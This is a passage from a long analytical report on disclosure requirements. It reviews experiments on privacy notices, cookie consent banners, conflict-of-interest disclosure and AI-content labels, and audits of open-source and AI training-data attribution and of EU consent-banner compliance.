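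Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University got a much more encouraging result with a standard table for privacy policies. Modelled on the nutrition label on food, the table always put the same kind of information in the same place. In 2009 they tested it online with 789 people, who saw a full policy, a layered policy with a short summary on top, the standard table, a shorter table or a short standard text. According to Kafalı (2017), in *Usable Privacy*, some tasks needed one row or column of the table, some required participants to combine what a company collected with whom it shared the data, and some asked them to compare two companies. The policies came from Microsoft, IBM, Target and Disney, with the names removed. People who used the standard formats found information more accurately and quickly and enjoyed it more, according to the abstract published by FPF, a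 privacy think tank.

The two experiments measured different things. Kelley's participants had a question to answer and the notice in front of them, so the experiment measured how well a format supports a search. Nobody asked Ben-Shahar and Chilton's survey respondents to search for anything, and a table that halves the time it takes to find a fact does not help people who are not looking for it.

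Kelley's participants could also compare companies, as nutrition labels let shoppers compare foods. The survey respondents saw only one policy, and if they disliked it they could only answer less frankly or leave. Some may not have cared who saw their answers, in which case no notice could have changed their behaviour. Others probably assumed that the people running a medical survey would treat them decently.

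Such prior assumptions can outweigh text that people do read. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked 1,441 Americans to read extracts from the privacy policies of Facebook and Google. Some read old versions that a court had found too vague to authorise the companies' practices, and others read new versions that described the same practices plainly. There was evidence that participants had read the extracts closely, but both groups gave the same answers. Many in each group considered Google's automated analysis of their email highly intrusive and believed they had agreed to it.

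Standard formats have limits even when people are searching. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* (2009), an earlier experiment from the same Carnegie Mellon group, compared three formats for six companies' policies and found that users could not reliably understand the practices described in any of them. The nutrition label was partly a response to that failure. *Read the Label* (2011) noted that the group had not yet tested whether the label affected which sites people chose to use. However, earlier work by Lorrie Cranor, a member of the group, had found that people changed their behaviour when search results clearly displayed privacy information, which they saw while still choosing between sites.

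Together, these experiments support standard formats mainly for readers who already have a question. Journalists comparing fifty apps resemble Kelley's participants, while someone in a hurry to install one app resembles Ben-Shahar and Chilton's.

### Consent buttons

People can ignore a privacy policy, but a cookie banner that covers half the page usually gets some response, so researchers have varied the choices on banners and measured how many people consent.

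In a field experiment, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the position, choices and wording of consent notices shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors responded more often to a notice at the bottom left of the screen than to one at the top. They were more willing to accept tracking when offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category of cookie or each company separately. Design nudges, such as ticking the boxes in advance, had a large effect. Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose.

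*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) combined a crawl of live consent banners with an experiment in which 40 people installed a browser extension that showed them eight banner designs as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the first screen, so that refusing took extra clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference.

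Forty people is a small sample, but a newer experiment tested the same design on 563 Americans. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) installed an extension on participants' browsers and randomised the banner each time they reached a new website. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. Where possible, the extension passed each choice on to the website, so the choice had real consequences.

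When the first screen offered "accept", "reject" and "settings" as equally easy choices, participants accepted all cookies on 65% of assigned sites and 61% of the sites they visited on their own. Hiding the reject button cut rejections on the assigned sites from 24% to about 6%, but acceptance rose by only 8 points, far less than Nouwens and colleagues found. The remaining participants closed the banner or went into the settings to choose particular cookies. Colours and button order changed choices by less than 4 points.

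Hiding the accept button had an even bigger effect in the other direction, cutting acceptance from 65% to about 19%, although accepting took only one extra click. A consent rate of 90% or 20% may reflect the banner's design as much as the visitors' preferences, so a regulator who wants to know what people prefer has to look at a design that makes every option equally easy.

Even then, participants closed the neutral banner without answering 22% of the time during ordinary browsing. More than half of them believed that this rejected the cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Utz and colleagues' estimate of one in a thousand and Farronato and colleagues' 61% are both plausible, because the German design treated doing nothing as refusal and required visitors to tick several boxes to consent.

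Farronato and colleagues also measured how much time banners take. A participant spent about 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 different websites in a week. If every site displayed a banner, that would take about six and a half minutes, worth $4 at the average American wage. They used a model of consumer choice to estimate that the best banner design would be worth about 60 cents a week more to each user than current American practice. Letting people set their preference once in the browser would be worth a further $3.70 compared with the best banner whose default everyone understood. These amounts depend on the model, which values the inconvenience of a banner by the time it takes. The ranking still fits the earlier argument about accumulation, because better banners would also interrupt people on every site.

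### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

These experiments all vary only the notice and hold the discloser's conduct fixed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) instead made the discloser a participant. They asked some students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, examined the jar more closely and suggested a figure. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one version the estimator learned about this incentive, and in another the adviser kept it secret.

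Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a secret conflict about $20, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the suggestions by $4, so these estimators still guessed about $1 higher than those who did not know of the conflict, and they earned less.

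Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Once advisers have warned estimators, they may feel entitled to exaggerate. They may also inflate their suggestions because they expect estimators to discount them. Estimators know that the advice is biased but not by how much, and the inflated figure still influences their estimates.

The experiment was a game with small sums and no lasting relationship, whereas a doctor or financial adviser has a reputation to protect. It still shows one way a true, short and well-understood disclosure can leave its reader worse off. Such a disclosure may count as meaningful compliance, but it would be a poor substitute for removing the conflict of interest.

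### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated text and images are often only two words, so they don't overload readers as privacy policies can, but readers still have to decide what a label implies about the content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how people respond to such labels in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had done all the work without human supervision.

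However, labeling a message as AI-written does not necessarily make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to participants' opinions, to how accurate they thought the message was or to whether they meant to share it.

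The two results are compatible, because readers can judge the arguments in a policy message for themselves but have little besides the source to go on when they judge a headline. By the definitions used for other disclosures, the label on the policy messages worked, because people noticed and understood it. It did not change their view of the argument, and perhaps it should not have, since being written by a machine does not make an argument worse.

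Labels also affect content that does not carry them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached fact-checking warnings to some false headlines. Participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they assumed that somebody had checked them. Adding a "verified" mark to some true headlines removed the effect, since participants could then see that unmarked headlines had not been checked.

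In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels in a survey experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labelling an AI image made the false claim it accompanied seem less credible, but it had the same effect on true claims. False claims illustrated with real photographs seemed more credible when other images carried labels. Participants were using a label about an image's origin as evidence of whether the accompanying claim was true.

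Viewers can reasonably be somewhat more confident in unlabelled images when some AI-generated images are labelled. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated and that half of those are labelled. Of the 850 images without a label, 150 are AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated falls from 30% to about 18%. Viewers are mistaken if they treat that 18% as zero, or if they forget that a genuine photograph can be used to support a false claim.

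The EU has now made such labels compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems professionally:

- Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. 
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Systems already on the market before August had until December 2026 to comply with this duty.
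- Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or to systems that sort people into categories by their physical features.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

People must receive this information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the system or the content.

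The marking duty requires marks intended for machines, so a watermark that no human can see may comply meaningfully if detection tools can find it. It informs the public only if a platform or browser reads it and displays a notice. The experiments on visible labels are more relevant to the deployers' duties. Many AI-generated items will appear without a visible label, because the law has exceptions and some people will ignore it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found misplaced trust in this situation. Article 50 also does not forbid unnecessary labels, so a cautious publisher could label everything that an AI tool has touched. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that accurate articles would then needlessly lose readers' trust.

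### What a short experiment leaves out

Most of these experiments test each person once, with one notice or a few labels, but under the duties people encounter thousands of them over years. Farronato and colleagues came closest to testing repetition, showing some participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and others at most once an hour. They found no significant difference in the participants' choices. But the test lasted only a week, and the participants were Americans, most of whom see fewer banners than Europeans do. People who have dismissed banners every day since 2018 may behave differently. So may people who have seen AI labels for several years, whose trust in unlabelled images could fade after they have been fooled a few times, or could become habitual.

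Randomised experiments are also badly suited to detecting the effect of intermediaries. They compare people who saw a notice with people who did not. If a newspaper reports an alarming clause on its front page, people in both groups hear about it, and the comparison shows no effect even though the disclosure has informed millions. Bakos and colleagues looked for this kind of effect by searching review sites, but their search covered one month, one kind of product and only what shoppers read online.

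Finally, the experimenter usually writes the disclosure, so most of these experiments cannot show whether a firm would behave better because it has to publish something. NameDrop had no real firm behind it that could remove the kidney clause out of embarrassment. Even the advisers in the coin experiment could change only their advice, because the researchers had assigned them their conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. The duty to disclose had made advice worse in the coin experiment, but in this one it improved advice before any reader had responded to a disclosure.

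## Audits of mass attribution lists

Researchers wrote the disclosures in most of those experiments, whereas auditors examine what disclosers publish in the ordinary course of business. Open-source attribution notices are a good place to start because companies have published them for decades and some now run to thousands of pages.

### What open licences require

The MIT licence and similar short "permissive" licences let anyone copy, change and sell a program. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and the author's copyright notice, usually a line with a year and a name. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2018), in *Killjoy DMCA*, describes this as the only requirement such licences place on users. Someone who omits the notice may lose the licence's permission, and ordinary copyright then applies.

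Creative Commons licences let reusers choose the form of the credit, but they must also link to the licence and say whether they changed the work. A caption under a photograph is usually enough. The MIT licence requires reusers to reproduce its notice word for word.

Neither kind of licence requires that anyone see the credit. Mitchell (2019) argues in *Require Credit For Your Software* that the usual open-source clauses "aren't really about credit". They seemed to be about credit when people installed software on their own computers, but he thinks that illusion ended once companies began to offer software as an online service. A company that runs an MIT-licensed program on its own servers doesn't distribute copies, so it doesn't have to provide the notice, even if millions of people use the service.

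### How notices pile up

Programmers build software from other software, and the required notices accumulate with each layer. If a program uses 20 components and each of those uses 20 more, its credit list needs 420 notices. A third layer at the same rate brings the total to 8,420, minus any overlaps. The law requires all of these notices, unlike the unnecessary warnings that cautious manufacturers put on safe products. Most of them repeat the same few licence texts with a different name at the top.

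Weinberg mentions a 15,385-page attribution document, which he found through Kate Downing, an open-source lawyer. He does not think it particularly unusual. At two minutes a page, it would take about thirteen 40-hour weeks to read. He reports Downing's view that the attribution requirement has little value in modern software, and doubts that such documents are much more than a chore for whoever maintains the program.

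Weinberg ran into the problem himself while updating his printer. The update tool asked him to accept a licence and then printed many pages of credits, of which he could see only the last. It credited "Ty Coon, President of Vice", with the date 1 April 1989. Weinberg, who knows open licences well, took this for a real credit and wondered in his post how much it meant to Ty Coon. Luis Villa, a lawyer who works on open licences, then pointed out that Ty Coon, a pun on "tycoon", is a made-up name in the sample notice at the end of older versions of the GPL, a widely used open-source licence. The tool had printed the whole licence, including the sample, which pushed the real author's name off the screen.

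### A credit file with three billion lines

Weinberg's hypothetical credit file for an AI model has the same problem on a larger scale. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 95 years to finish its roughly 3 billion lines. That length is realistic, since Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds 2.7 billion pages, and the LAION-400M dataset adds 400 million captioned images.

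An author checking the file for her work would first need somebody to build a search page, because at 80 characters a line the file would take up about 240 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary text editor can open. Even then, a search for her name would probably find nothing. Creative Commons points out that a developer who trains on public web pages may know only the address of each page, and that a page may contain one person's article, other people's comments and a third party's photographs. The author would have to search for addresses, including those of any sites that had copied her work without telling her.

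Someone who found her work listed in the file would know that the developer had used it, which would help if she wanted to object. Credit usually means that other people learn about her, but no user of the model would come across her entry by accident. Other developers would get more from the file. For example, they could check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, or leave out a source that had caused trouble. If they are among the file's intended readers, it would be meaningful compliance for them.

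Weinberg raises problems that better search would not solve. When the model writes a poem, a flat list credits a page of calculus exercises as much as a page of poetry. Developers also use other AI models to sort and label training data, and it is unclear whether the list should also include those models' sources. A company that adapts someone else's model may never have seen the original list.

Villa had described much of this eight years earlier, in posts about ordinary databases. In *Copyleft and data* (2016) he cites a biological dataset that combined more than 11,000 sources. Each query draws on different data and so needs a different list of credits. The least bad solution he could think of was to tag every field with its licence and have software assemble the credits for each answer. He knew of at least one company that did this internally, but expected most companies to break the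 licences or leave compliance to their users.

### Audits of AI datasets and models

Weinberg's file also depends on the developer knowing where everything came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, tested how well people who share datasets keep track of their sources. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to tasks such as following instructions.

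For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence they could find in the original paper and on the sites that host or index the data. They then looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code, and classified it as allowing commercial use, non-commercial use or academic use only. They compared their result with the labels on three sites that developers rely on: GitHub, where programmers store and share code; Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets; and Papers with Code, an index of research.

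| Site | No licence given | Same category as the auditors | Too permissive | Same category, where the auditors found a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 20% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 37% |

The last column, calculated from the audit's counts, covers only the 1,288 datasets for which the annotators found a licence. It is lower than the overall match rate because that rate also counts a blank label as correct when the annotators found no licence. On GitHub, about two thirds of the "too permissive" cases are restricted datasets with no label at all. Only 9% of all the datasets had a GitHub label that wrongly allowed commercial use or listed a permission the authors had not given, compared with 15% on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for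 a licence on its data.

Careful searching reduced the share of datasets without a licence to 31%, which means that much of the missing information existed but had been lost between the authors and the sites. Most of the licences require attribution, but Longpre and colleagues observe that developers who train on hundreds of datasets commonly cite none of them, or cite only the collection, which often does not meet the licence terms. To make attribution easier, the researchers built a tool that generates a "data provenance card", a structured bibliography that programs can search and developers can combine when they merge datasets.

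A year later, the initiative extended the audit in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024). It covered 3,916 datasets and traced them one step further back, to the terms of the websites or AI models that their material came from. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, by volume, came from datasets with some non-commercial restriction on at least one source. The restriction often came from companies such as OpenAI, which forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competitor. Courts may not enforce all of these terms against people who never agreed to them. A developer who credits a dataset and follows its licence may still know little about what its original sources allowed.

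*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to the GitHub applications that use them, then checked whether those labelled with MIT or similar licences included the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models included both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Of the 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations, only seven had both.

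Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of the two sites explains part of the gap. GitHub users conventionally add a separate licence file to each project, while Hugging Face users mostly name a licence on the description page. A page that only says "MIT" appears to grant permission, but it lacks the notice that the next developer would need to pass on.

When a model came with a complete notice, applications kept that notice in only 121 of 2,104 links, or 5.75%. The other 94% did not necessarily break the licence, because the test looked for the same notice word for word and did not count acknowledgements in the developer's own words. An application that fetches the model from Hugging Face each time it runs may also pass on no copy, and would then owe no notice, like the online services that Mitchell describes. The audit could follow only models whose developers say what data they used,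 about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Still, it suggests that AI developers mostly have no attribution list, whereas the problem in Downing's example is a list that is too long.

### Crediting sources at the moment of output

If a list of everything that went into a model is unreadable or missing, a developer could credit sources when the model produces an answer. In March 2026 Creative Commons called attribution essential and said that developers can credit training data in bulk, by naming a dataset such as LAION or listing web domains. Tracing an answer to particular training documents is hard, because the same information appears in many places and a model does not look up its sources after training. But a system that fetches a news article before answering can link to it. Creative Commons also warns that impractical requirements could deter legitimate reuse, and expects attribution to depend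 partly on policy and social norms.

Authors Alliance (2026), an American authors' organisation, reported a firmer view from a workshop it held that February with authors, copyright lawyers and people who work closely with AI companies. The refrain was "Inference is the place for solutions, not training", where inference is the stage at which a finished model produces output. Participants described a model trained on Icelandic literature with the authors' names left in. It imitated individual authors so well that they were unhappy, and removing their names would have served them better. The workshop is weak evidence of what authors in general want, since the report names no participants. AI companies also have an interest in a conclusion that would spare them from documenting their training data.

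American law does little to make AI tools credit sources in their output. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under a 1998 law against removing copyright information from works, alleging that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), a federal appeals court accepted that the programmers plausibly faced a substantial risk of injury, but upheld the dismissal of this claim. It held that the tools create new works that never contained the copyright information, so they do not remove it from a copy of an existing work. The court did not consider whether the companies had broken the same law during training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument.

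Developers can credit sources in a system's output in several ways, which provide different kinds of proof. The simplest is to cite a page that the system has just retrieved. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a guest article from July 2026, explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, splits retrieved material into numbered passages and cites the passages that support a claim by number. Claude's optional Citations feature copies quotations directly from the source, so they match exactly. Models from the French company Pleias write out the quotations themselves, which is more flexible but cannot fully guarantee a match.

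A citation like this lets the user check whether the source exists and supports the claim. It does not prove the answer came from that source, because a model may have learned the fact in training and then cited a page that agrees with it. The article cites a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of answers from leading search-enabled models gave no source.

A developer can also search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this, built by the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, about as many as Weinberg's file has lines, in about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. It is fast because an index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a computer can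 look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest runs of words that appear both in the answer and in the training data, and keeps those that are long or unusual. It then fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance.

A match proves that the exact words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The lack of a match proves even less, because the model may have paraphrased. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables and functions in pieces of code and then tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces. On pieces of more than about 15 tokens (words or fragments of words), each new name interrupted the match, and OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage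 points below a rival method on how high it ranked the true source. A programmer would therefore probably get no credit for code that a model had reproduced with the names changed.

The most ambitious approach is to estimate which training documents influenced the answer. The ideal test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but this is impractical for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Computing them exactly requires a table of how every parameter in the model interacts with every other. For a model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, that table has a billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. According to the Creative Commons article, these can be fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable as models grow, and different methods are likely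 to disagree about the same document.

Even a perfect estimate would leave open how to share credit fairly. Suppose two websites carry the same fact, and the model would give the same answer after losing either one, but not both. Removing one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each source's contribution over every possible combination, would give each site half the credit. This is more sensible, but it depends on a choice about how to share credit as well as on facts about the model. An influential document also may not come with its author's name.

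How much attribution is enough depends on what the author wants. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blanket licence fee may satisfy authors who want to be paid, even if individual answers are not traced. Authors who are trying to build a reputation need their names beside the work. Those who earn their living from visits to their websites may lose out even with a link, because readers who have the answer often do not click.

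### The case for keeping long lists

Villa's *Public licenses and data* (2016) recommends that data projects give up compulsory credit, release their data into the public domain, and write down what the community expects of reusers, including credit. Few people can afford to enforce a licence in court, and Villa thinks academic norms limit plagiarism about as well as licences limit violations. But norms work best on people who care what the community thinks of them, and his *Copyleft, attribution, and data* (2016) describes corporate legal departments that quietly exploit loopholes in data licences.

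The same post reports that when Creative Commons reviewed its first set of licences, 97–98% of users had chosen one that required attribution. People evidently care about credit, even when they ask for nothing else. The figure does not measure whether they would value credit in a file that nobody opens, and Villa suspects that automatic credit means less to people than credit from another person.

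Long attribution lists can also show where a component is used. Daniel Stenberg wrote curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, whose licence requires a notice much like MIT's. His *car brands running curl* (2025) lists 47 brands with cars that contain it, from Alfa Romeo to Volvo. He and some strangers who helped him identified the brands from notices in manuals and on dashboard screens. None of the manufacturers had told him, and none sponsors the project or pays for support. A short summary of the main components would probably have left curl out.

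Some car owners also find the notices, which include Stenberg's name and email address. In *Emails*, he explains that people who get no help from the manufacturer sometimes write to him. *I have Toyota Corola*, a collection of these messages, includes one from a Hungarian driver who had found Stenberg's name in the manual of a new Opel, misunderstood why it was there, and wanted help with the car's Wi-Fi menu.

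A better layout could prevent some of that confusion. AboutCode's *Best Practices for Open Source Software (OSS) Attribution* praises the credits page in Google's Chrome browser, which lists components by project and links each one to its home page and its licence. Readers can click through to find out what a component does and who makes it, and the full notices remain available as evidence.

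## Audits of consent banners

A consent banner gives users a choice, and what the website may legally do next depends on that choice. Auditors can therefore compare the banner's design with the law and test whether tracking stops when they refuse. By contrast, a company can ship an attribution notice and never learn whether anyone opened it.

### What counts as consent

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores anything on a visitor's device or reads anything from it. It makes narrow exceptions for transmitting a message and for providing a service the visitor has asked for, such as remembering what is in a shopping basket. Until 2009 websites only had to let people object. According to *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), lawmakers began requiring consent particularly because Sony had secretly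 installed software on the computers of people who played its music CDs.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Visitors must be able to refuse without penalty, agree to one purpose (such as visitor statistics) without agreeing to another (such as advertising profiles), and learn beforehand who wants the data and why. They must also show their agreement by a clear action. The website must be able to prove all this later, and Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

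In 2019 the EU Court of Justice applied the test for consent to Planet49, a German company that ran an online prize draw. The entry page had a pre-ticked box by which entrants agreed to cookies that would track their browsing for advertising. The Court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who does so has read the text beside it. It also held that the rule protects the device whether or not the cookies hold personal data, and that websites must tell visitors how long cookies last and whether other companies can read them. The Court read the pre-GDPR definition of consent just as strictly. Nouwens and colleagues conclude that websites' duties hardly changed in 2018, and that banners probably multiplied that year because websites feared the GDPR's fines.

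Neither the GDPR nor the ePrivacy Directive mentions a reject button. Regulators infer that one is required from the rule that consent must be a free choice, but they disagree about details. The French authority treats closing a banner as a refusal, while the Swedish one does not. The Danish authority objects to a green accept button, and few others have expressed a view on colour.

### How one click reaches hundreds of firms

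Most websites install consent-management software from companies such as Usercentrics, OneTrust or CookieYes instead of writing their own banners. On websites that sell advertising, the software often follows the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard run by IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body.

Advertising firms that join the framework register, receive a number and choose their purposes from a common list. The banner shows the visitor these firms and purposes. When the visitor clicks, the banner's software writes a short code that records a yes or no for each purpose and each firm, and stores it in the browser. Other scripts on the page can request the code from the software. When the page has an advertising slot to fill, it sends the code with its request to an exchange, which forwards both to firms that might bid. Each firm is supposed to look up its own number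 and leave the visitor's data alone if the code records a no.

One click on a consent banner can authorise many companies. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reproduces a German magazine's banner that offers readers a choice between paying €4 and accepting possible profiling by 207 third parties.

A bidder sees the code that records a user's choice but not the banner that collected it, so a "yes" from a banner with no visible way to refuse looks the same as a "yes" from a fair one. Nothing in the code stops a firm from ignoring a "no". In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the code can be personal data and that IAB Europe shares legal responsibility for how its members record users' choices.

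### How many banners meet the minimum

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) examined 680 consent banners from five leading consent platforms, collected by crawling the 10,000 most popular British websites. A banner passed if it required an explicit act, made refusing as easy as accepting, and left optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% passed. Just over half had some optional boxes ticked in advance, a few months after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that pre-ticked boxes do not give valid consent.

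The 2025 study is far larger. In August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues tried to visit the 10,000 most popular websites under each of 31 countries' national domains, such as .fr or .pl, though some small countries had fewer. They reached 254,148 websites, 94% of those on their lists. The lists excluded popular .com sites, so the results describe sites under each country's domain rather than the sites a typical person there visits.

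The researchers' program waits ten seconds for a page to load, moves the mouse to trigger any banner that appears only when a user is active, and looks for elements that float above the rest of the page. It keeps those that contain one of 363 phrases common in banners, in the official languages of all the countries studied. It finds the buttons by comparing their text with 4,081 labels, which the researchers had sorted by hand into accept, reject, settings, save and pay. It then uses each button's size, colour and contrast to score how much the button stands out.

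The researchers checked the program's results by hand on 3,100 screenshots. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a tool's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.99 for finding banners and 0.98 or 0.99 for accept, reject and settings buttons, but only 0.82 for finding tick boxes and 0.67 for detecting whether they were already ticked.

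About 67% of websites had a banner. Of these banners, 88% had an accept button on the first screen and 45% had a reject button. Another 9% offered no choice. To meet the researchers' minimum, a banner had to have accept and reject buttons on the first screen that were about equally prominent, no pre-ticked optional boxes, and some way for visitors to choose between purposes. Only 15% met this minimum, ranging from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia. The most common fault, in 56% of banners, was a missing reject button. In Denmark, 72% of banners had a reject button, but only 17% met the minimum.

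The minimum is lenient because the program did not check what the banner told people, whether they could withdraw consent later, or whether tracking began before they answered. The true compliance rate must be lower, and Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) overstates compliance by describing these banners as fully compliant. The study also did not examine whether the 33% of websites without a banner tracked people without asking.

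The two crawls covered different websites and used different tests, so their figures of 11.8% and 15% do not show a trend. Individual faults have become rarer. Most crawls around 2020 found reject buttons on fewer than 10% of banners, and among banners with tick boxes, the share with pre-ticked boxes has fallen from about half to 17%.

The software's supplier predicted compliance better than any other factor measured. Consent platforms supplied 67% of the banners, and three companies accounted for almost 38% of those.

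| Consent platform | Banners found | Share meeting the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |

Nouwens and colleagues calculated that the choice of consent platform explains 18% of the variation in compliance. Guidance from the national regulator explains less than 1%, and a history of fines had no detectable effect. The 18% may be too high, because the calculation appears to include domains without a banner, which could not pass, so part of it may reflect the difference between having a purchased banner and having none. Nouwens and colleagues also warn against concluding that fines do not work, since no complete record of them exists and their effect could depend on size, date and publicity. Still, the results suggest that enforcing the law through platforms would be efficient,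 because a regulator that persuaded Usercentrics or CookieYes to change its templates could reach more websites than it could investigate individually.

### What happens after a refusal

Singh and colleagues built a tool called UMBRA to test whether reject buttons work, which a crawl of banner designs cannot show. It records a website's cookies when the page loads and after the banner is accepted, refused or closed. After a refusal, it waits 30 seconds to catch cookies that are set late. Between January and October 2025 they ran it on 14,000 websites: 10,000 of the world's most popular, 2,000 from the EU and 2,000 with American .us addresses. It found 1,960 banners, 838 of them on the EU sites.

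On the EU sites, 44% of banners appeared only after the page had set cookies that required consent. Cookies persisted after a refusal on 23%. Refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61%. The tool found no way to withdraw consent on 42%. Of the 480 banners where it found one, 275 made withdrawing harder than agreeing by the tool's criteria. These criteria are strict, since a banner failed if its first screen did not tell visitors they could change their minds.

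The 23% is the most important of these figures and the least certain. UMBRA's rule counts any cookie that remains after a refusal, but a website may need a cookie to remember the refusal. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, point out that without one the banner would reappear on every page. Strictly necessary cookies are also legal, so some of the 196 websites may have done nothing wrong. The figure could also be too low, because it is a share of all banners, including many that hide the reject option, and because the tool does not count tracking that uses no cookies. Singh and colleagues did find that advertising companies dominated the outside firms whose cookies survived a refusal, which is hard to explain by strictly necessary cookies.

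The study's headline accuracy of 99%, measured on 500 websites that a researcher labelled by hand, is for the easiest test, whether a banner lacks a plain definition of a cookie. Since 490 of the banners lacked one, a tool that flagged every banner would have scored 98%. Accuracy on the other tests ranged from 92% to 99%. When UMBRA flagged a banner for omitting the purposes of tracking, it was wrong about one time in seven. Singh and colleagues report no such scores for the two cookie tests, only that a simpler crawler collected the same cookies.

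UMBRA's checks for older design tricks probably failed, because some of its results conflict with each other and with earlier work. It found no banner that made people open a second screen to refuse, yet it found that refusing took extra clicks on most banners. A few months earlier, Nouwens and colleagues had found that a missing reject button was the most common fault. The study is good evidence that some websites keep tracking people who refuse, but weaker evidence of how many do.

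### Why these banners persist

Websites earn more when visitors accept tracking. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, argues that this incentive explains the design of banners better than confusion about the law does, and that new tricks will replace old ones as long as websites and advertisers choose the design. Consent platforms do not correct for this, because their customers are the websites. They sell the banner as a way to comply. Websites install it much as the employers in Edelman's research adopted grievance procedures, and can point to it if anybody complains.

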